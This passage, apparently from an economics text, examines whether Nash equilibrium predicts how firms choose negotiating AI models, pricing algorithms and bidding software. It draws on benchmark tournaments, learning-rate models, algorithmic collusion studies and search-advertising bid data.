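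Knowledge of rivals can matter as much for software that learns as for people who write programs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) ran a tournament between nine kinds of negotiating agent in a market with scarce demand. An agent trained only on isolated negotiations closed far fewer deals once rival agents were competing for the same customers. Training the same kind of agent against rivals prevented this collapse, but it then failed because of a fault unrelated to strategy, in which some of its inputs in deployment had different values from those it had seen in training.

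## Firms that choose models, pricing algorithms and bidding algorithms

The students and competition entrants wrote their own designs, but a firm is more likely to pick a model from a supplier's list, or to buy a pricing or bidding program and adjust a few settings. Researchers have computed equilibria for several of these choices, and these equilibria can be compared with some market data from online advertising, petrol and used phones.

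### Equilibria computed from measured contests

Madmon and Tennenholtz use measured payoffs instead of invented ones in one table. The data come from GLEE, a benchmark in which 13 language models bargain, trade and try to persuade one another. Two designers, Alice and Bob, each choose one of the models for a bargaining game in which Alice's agent makes the first offer. Each cell shows the two agents' average payoffs over dozens of bargaining conditions, which differ in, for example, the cost of delay, the number of rounds and what the agents know.

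The table has one equilibrium, in which Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a payoff of about 0.047 and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about 0.026. Newer models have since replaced all thirteen, so the prediction is out of date, but anyone could repeat the method with current models.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then suppose that the platform allows only Google's Gemini models. In the new equilibrium, Alice chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the total payoff rises by about 11%, from 0.073 to 0.081. But they get this result only by also excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they call outdated. If it is allowed, there is a second equilibrium in which both designers choose it and the total payoff is lower than with no restriction. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the full game, so at least one designer must do better by switching to another supplier's model, which the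 restriction prevents.

A platform that restricted its catalogue to one model family would therefore need to know which equilibrium its users would reach. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash on the grounds that designers would avoid an old model also raises a problem for the theory. If they would avoid it even when it is their best reply, they are not choosing as the Nash prediction assumes.

In another scheme, the platform recommends pairs of models at random and gives vouchers to designers who follow the recommendation. The total payoff rises to 0.095. After subtracting the cost of the vouchers, the gain over the original equilibrium is about 20%, if designers trust the measured payoffs enough to comply.

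These calculations treat the averages as exact, but luck alone can produce an equilibrium. If all thirteen models were equally good and their averages differed only by luck, each cell would have a 1 in 13 chance of holding Alice's best reply to Bob's model and the same chance of holding Bob's best reply to Alice's. If the two players' errors were also unrelated, the 169 cells would contain one equilibrium on average. Finding a single equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the models differ in quality. An analyst could check how much the result depends on luck by resampling the recorded games, solving the table again each time and counting how often the same pair of models comes out.

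The table is also limited to models, although prompts alone made a large difference in the negotiation competition. An equilibrium among the thirteen models may no longer be an equilibrium when designers can also change the prompt.

### When a supplier releases another model

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, use the same 13 models to study what happens when the list of available models grows. They add a regulator, who chooses the rules of the interaction, such as whether the agents know each other's circumstances and whether they may send messages. The regulator works out the Nash equilibrium between Alice and Bob under each set of rules, then picks the rules that give the fairest or the most efficient result. Shapira and colleagues start with every subset of two to twelve models, add one more model, and recompute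 the equilibria and the regulator's choice. This gives 53,079 comparisons for each combination of game type and regulator's goal.

In the main example, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Alice uses Llama 3.3 and gets 0.49, while Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets 0.50. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the old rules she would use it, which would give her 0.51 and Bob 0.40, and the fairness score would fall from 1.000 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which each agent knows how much the other loses from delay. In the new equilibrium, Alice uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gets 0.52, Bob uses Gemini 2.0 Flash and gets 0.46, and the fairness score is 0.990. The release of Gemini 1.5 Pro makes Alice better off and Bob worse off, even though neither of them uses it.

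Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It accounts for up to about 30% of the cases in which a release helps one side and hurts the other. But in bargaining games with a regulator who wants fairness, the share rises from 25.0% to 40.6% when the regulator may ban one model, because a release can then change the ban as well as the rules.

The example depends on the regulator. Under fixed rules, any equilibrium in which nobody uses the new model was already an equilibrium before the release. If the old game had only one equilibrium, an unused model can't change the prediction. If it had several, the new model might eliminate one by giving some player a better reply. Shapira and colleagues deal with multiple equilibria by averaging their payoffs, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't describe an outcome that would occur. In the message-format example, each designer's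 average over the three equilibria is about 2.97, a payoff that neither gets in any of them.

Estimation error is also more serious here, because Shapira and colleagues need a separate table for each set of rules. If GLEE's roughly 80,000 games are spread evenly, each cell is based on about 20 games for bargaining and trading, and about 10 for persuasion. If the payoff from a single game has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.022 for an average of 20 games and about 0.032 for the difference between two such averages. Alice's gain in the example, 0.03, is no larger than that second error. The regulator's decision depended on an even smaller difference, 0.014 on the fairness scale, which would lead few real regulators to rewrite disclosure rules.

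Making 53,079 comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because they all reuse the same 13 models and payoff estimates. Still, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases. Even if errors produced many of these changes, an analyst who relies on computed equilibria should expect to revise the forecast often.

### Choosing how fast an algorithm learns

Firms that buy pricing software may face a simpler decision, such as how quickly the software should react. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two firms whose algorithms choose between a high and a low price, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma.

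| | Firm 2: high price | Firm 2: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high price** | (8, 8) | (-3, 9) |
| **Firm 1: low price** | (9, -3) | (-1, -1) |

The low price is dominant. An analyst who applied Nash equilibrium to a single round of pricing would predict low prices from the start.

Each algorithm begins with a 90% chance of setting the high price and lowers it gradually, in the direction that raises its current profit. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two firms' chances of setting the high price, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the learning rates that the firms choose. Until one of them reaches zero, the chances fall according to

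$$\dot x = -\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(2-y), \qquad \dot y = -\frac{\gamma_2}{2}(2-x).$$

The term $2-y$ is Firm 1's expected gain from undercutting. The gain is 1 if its rival is certain to set the high price (Firm 1 earns 9 instead of 8) and 2 if its rival is certain to set the low price (−1 instead of −3). So the faster Firm 1 cuts its price, the more Firm 2 gains by cutting too, and the faster Firm 2's algorithm lowers its price. Economists call prices in such a market strategic complements.

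The firms care about all the profit they earn along the way, with later profit discounted at a rate of 1. If Firm 2's learning rate is 1, Firm 1's best reply is about 0.908. In equilibrium, both firms choose about 0.479. Solving the equations for the rates 0.479 and 1 gives these average payoffs:

| | Firm 2: rate 0.479 | Firm 2: rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: rate 0.479** | (4.29, 4.29) | (2.46, 4.24) |
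| **Firm 1: rate 1** | (4.24, 2.46) | (2.52, 2.52) |

High prices disappear after about 2.5 units of time if both firms choose the slow rate, and after about 1.2 if both choose the fast one. A firm that wrongly picks the fast rate against a slow rival loses only about 0.04, but its rival loses more than 1.8. Because its own loss is so small, the firm would hardly notice its mistake, and a few test runs would not be enough to correct it.

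The table also shows that the prediction depends on which designs are available. If the software offers only these two rates, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms choose the slow rate and one in which both choose the fast rate. A firm should then choose the slow rate only if it thinks there is at least a 56% chance that its rival will do the same. With every rate available, both choosing 1 is no longer an equilibrium, since each firm would prefer 0.908. But switching would gain a firm only 0.0015, so two firms that start at 1 may well stay there.

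Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that equilibria in which firms choose slow-learning algorithms exist for a range of payoffs and starting prices, though not in every market with strategic complements. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms that discount future profit half as heavily choose algorithms that learn half as fast, and high prices last twice as long.

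The result changes if undercutting gains a firm at least as much against a high-price rival as against a low-price one. In the example, this would happen if each firm earned 6 instead of 8 when both set high prices. Undercutting would then gain 3 against a high price and 2 against a low one. In this case a faster algorithm slows its rival down, so each firm always wants to learn faster. The model sets no upper limit on the learning rate, so there is no best reply and no equilibrium. If the software has a maximum speed, both firms choose it. The theory then makes a clear prediction, but one that depends on a limit the software company sets.

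In the version with complements, prices are out of equilibrium while the algorithms are learning, even when the firms' choices of algorithm are in equilibrium. A test of whether Nash equilibrium predicts designers' choices therefore has to look at the algorithms they choose rather than the prices.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

A firm may also gain by giving its agent the wrong goal. Kolumbus and Nisan analyze this for two firms whose no-regret agents choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36.

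If Firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. That would be more than the profit-maximizing output if Firm 2's agent kept producing 1/6, but Firm 2's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and Firm 1's true profit rises 12.5% to 1/32. Firm 2's profit falls to 1/64, so it has a reason to understate its cost too. In the equilibrium between the firms, both report 2/5, produce 1/5 and earn 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest.

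An analyst who knew the true costs and assumed they were reported honestly would underestimate output by a sixth. The agents do reach the Nash equilibrium of the game described to them, but that game differs from the one their owners are playing.

The Nash prediction can fail even when a player has a dominant choice. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a player with a dominant choice gets 2 if it reports its payoffs honestly. If it exaggerates one of them, its agent uses the dominated choice half the time, the other agent adapts, and the player gets 3. The second player can then gain by misreporting too, and the two can end up with nearly 3 and 4, which is better for both than reporting honestly.

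This works because the first player's behavior changes the other agent's best reply. It wouldn't work in the bargaining-tool example, where Designer 2's agent would learn to use the cheap model with the tool no matter what Designer 1's agent did. A prediction based on dominance is therefore more reliable when every designer has a dominant choice than when only one does.

Whether an auction normally encourages honest bidding does not predict whether users will be honest with their own bidding agents. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, yet users can gain by lying to their agents about what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, bidders normally bid less than the item is worth to them, but Kolumbus and Nisan report that users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

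### Using an agent or setting prices by hand

A firm considering a pricing agent may check only whether it would earn more with the agent than by setting prices itself, without comparing the agent with every other possible agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calls the result an adoption equilibrium, in which every firm earns at least as much with its agent as it would by switching to a no-regret strategy, which represents a person pricing sensibly by hand. Nash equilibrium instead requires the agent to do at least as well as every alternative strategy.

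The weaker requirement is probably closer to how firms buy software, but it rules out fewer outcomes. In the bargaining-tool example, a similar test would require each designer to do better than with one familiar fallback, such as the expensive model without the tool. Two cheap models and no tool would pass, since Designer 1 gets 4.62 instead of 3.41 and Designer 2 gets 3.85 instead of 2.24. The Nash equilibrium would also pass. Only the Nash test rules out two cheap models and no tool, because Designer 2 could gain 0.05 by adding the tool.

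Collina and colleagues use the concept to ask whether agents can keep prices high when one seller stops using its agent. Their model has $N$ sellers with no costs. In every round, each seller sets a price between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price gets the whole sale, and sellers who tie share it. Suppose every agent charges 1 until somebody charges less, and then charges $1/N$ forever. Each seller earns $1/N$ per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts the others earns more for one round and then slightly less than $1/N$ per round, so it gains almost nothing over a long game.

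If a person takes over from one of the agents and undercuts anyway, the price falls to about $1/N$. A better-designed threat can keep it at about

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N},$$

which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can do much better if the seller who switches was earning no more than the median. Such a seller was earning at most about $2/N$, since the sellers together can't earn more than 1. By the definition of adoption equilibrium, it can't earn more by hand. But if the others kept their prices high, a no-regret seller would learn to undercut them and would earn much more than that.

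Prices can stay high in two ways. The seller that switches may be the most profitable one, which the others may have been threatening less severely. Or the remaining agents may detect the change and settle on a new equilibrium that accounts for it, and the price can then remain near 1 with any number of sellers. To predict what happens after one firm abandons its agent, an observer therefore has to know whether the other agents can adapt.

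### What advertisers' bids reveal

Search advertising provides the most detailed field data on automated choices. Advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay when somebody clicks. Each may take part in many auctions an hour, often through bidding software. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), there is plenty of evidence that regular bidders' bids move in cycles and aren't in equilibrium in the individual auctions.

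Cycles in bids are evidence against a Nash equilibrium in which every bidder keeps to one best bid. They are also evidence against a mixed equilibrium, because a rival could predict the next step of a regular cycle and exploit it. They are consistent with no-regret learning, which allows bids to keep changing.

Economists traditionally infer what a click is worth to each advertiser by assuming that the observed bids are best replies. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders have low regret. They calculate the advertiser's regret for each possible value of a click, then choose the value that minimizes regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

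Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing, chosen because their bids changed often. About 30% of the listings (individual advertisements with their own bids) had almost no regret. Among the rest, regret by this measure was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value of a click. The researchers interpret these results as showing that bidding had settled down for the listings with almost no regret, while bidders were still learning for many of the others.

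That is weak support for equilibrium even among the settled listings, because the method assigns each advertiser the value per click that makes its bids look best. Suppose a bid of $0.50 brings 50 clicks and costs $20 in total, a bid of $1 brings 100 clicks for $60, and a bid of $1.50 brings 120 clicks for $100. An advertiser that set its bid to $1 long ago and forgot about it would have no regret if a click were worth anything from $0.80 to $2. Without separate evidence of what clicks are worth, the method can't distinguish this advertiser from one that worked out its best reply.

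Laboratory data avoid this problem, because the researchers know the true payoffs. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) compares three ways of inferring payoffs from people's choices in twelve games with two choices each. Assuming equilibrium gave an average error of about 3.1 across the games. Choosing the payoff with the least regret reduced the error only slightly, to about 3.0. Averaging over all the candidate payoffs, with more weight on those with less regret, reduced it to about 2.2 and was more accurate than assuming equilibrium in eleven of the twelve games.

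Prediction is a harder test than inference. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) used two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders. They fitted each rule to the first 90% of a bidder's record and predicted the remaining bids. In a second test, on 260 bidders who bid noticeably more during the day, they fitted the rules to nighttime bids and predicted daytime bids. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid.

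| Prediction rule | Last part of the record | Day bids from night bids |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Best reply to the whole record | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best reply to the last hour, with a penalty for large changes | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Small step in the profitable direction | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Statistical model of the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

The plain best reply predicted poorly in the first test, and adding a penalty for large changes cut its error by more than half. Bidders seem to have moved in a sensible direction but slowly, perhaps because of caution, the effort of paying attention, or software that limits each change. The statistical model did best in the first test, although it used no information about profits, but it lost its advantage when conditions changed. Predicting how bidders will react to something new therefore requires a theory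 of what they are trying to achieve.

Noti and Syrgkanis describe the plain best reply as the traditional assumption, but that rule responds to last hour's competition, so it matches equilibrium play only when the market is stable. All the economic rules also used click values that the researchers had estimated by assuming low regret, which may have disadvantaged the best-reply rule. The predictions improved further when the researchers assumed that advertisers also care about being seen, whether or not anyone clicks. Some apparent departures from best reply may therefore reflect the analyst's mistakes about what bidders want.

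This evidence doesn't show whether the advertisers chose the right bidding software. An advertiser might have chosen a slow program because it makes rivals bid less aggressively, as in the learning-rate example. Its bids would then look like poor replies every hour. To test whether the advertisers' choices of software were in equilibrium, a researcher would have to know which programs each advertiser could have used and how rivals' programs would have responded.

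### Prices after firms adopt algorithms

Pricing data have the same weakness. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, studied an online marketplace for used smartphones. They assumed that sellers have low regret, inferred the sellers' costs from their prices, and found lower markups than on centralized platforms. These estimates are useful if the assumption is right, but they don't test it. Under a different theory of how sellers behave, the same prices would imply different costs and therefore different markups.

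Collina and colleagues cite several studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices in real markets, including a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Higher prices after adoption are evidence against the simplest Nash prediction, in which sellers of identical goods compete the price down to cost in every period, but not against Nash equilibrium in general, because threats can sustain high prices when sellers meet repeatedly.

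Several other explanations also fit. The algorithms might be learning slowly, because their owners wanted this or nobody changed the default. Competing stations might have bought from the same supplier. Each owner might have found only that the software earned more than manual pricing, which is enough for an adoption equilibrium. Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by tracking prices over time. If the algorithms are learning slowly, high prices should eventually fall. If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, undercutting should lead to a sharp response. If one ordinary seller goes back to manual pricing, the price should fall unless the other sellers' software adapts.

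Researchers have begun to study markets with both people and algorithms in the laboratory. Collina and colleagues report that in two of these experiments, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, while in a third, mixed markets sometimes had lower prices than markets with only people. In all of these experiments, the researchers could control who used an algorithm, whereas a petrol station chooses for itself and may adopt one because it already expects margins to rise.

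### Do buyers of AI models consider their rivals?

All the equilibrium models in this section assume that a firm considers what its rivals will deploy. A firm might instead buy the AI model with the best benchmark scores, or the cheapest one that does the job, without considering its rivals' agents. The studies of bids and prices can't rule this out for AI models, because they have data on what the software did but not on why the firm chose it.

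Shapira and colleagues explain that better data are hard to get because logs from deployed agents are scarce and private, and usually don't record what each side gained. The logs also cover only the models that firms used. To decide whether a firm made its best reply, a researcher needs to know how the other models would have done against the same rival, so Shapira and colleagues use a benchmark.

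In some markets, even complete purchase records would not show whether firms take account of each other. In the bargaining-tool example, Designer 2 would choose the cheap model with the tool even if it never thought about its rival, because that design is dominant. Records would be more informative in the message-format example, because firms that ignored each other would choose formats that don't match. Matching formats would suggest that firms do take account of each other, but they could also come from a default setting that neither firm changed.

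The following observations differ in how much they would tell a researcher about designers:

| Observation | Evidence against | Still compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Bids that follow a regular cycle | Nash equilibrium in each auction | Learning; equilibrium in the choice of software |
| A bid or design that never changes | Constant experimentation | Nash equilibrium; self-confirming equilibrium; habit |
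| High prices after adoption | Nash equilibrium in a single period | Threats in a repeated game; slow learning; a shared supplier |
| A new model soon after a rival's new model | Little, if a supplier has just released one | Best replies; imitation; a common response to the release |
| A new model only after learning what the rival uses | Firms that ignore rivals | Nash equilibrium; level-k reasoning; best-reply dynamics |

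A platform for negotiating agents could run the experiment needed for the last observation. It could tell a random half of its users, but not the other half, which models their counterparties usually deploy. The platform would have to choose a setting in which the best model depends on the counterparty's model, and measure the payoffs for each pair of models beforehand. If both groups chose the same models, either the informed users ignored what their counterparties deploy or users had already guessed it correctly. Asking both groups to forecast their counterparties' models before choosing their own would help to distinguish these explanations. If the informed users instead chose models that do better against those counterparties, the platform could publish updated figures on model use each month and see whether users' choices stopped changing.
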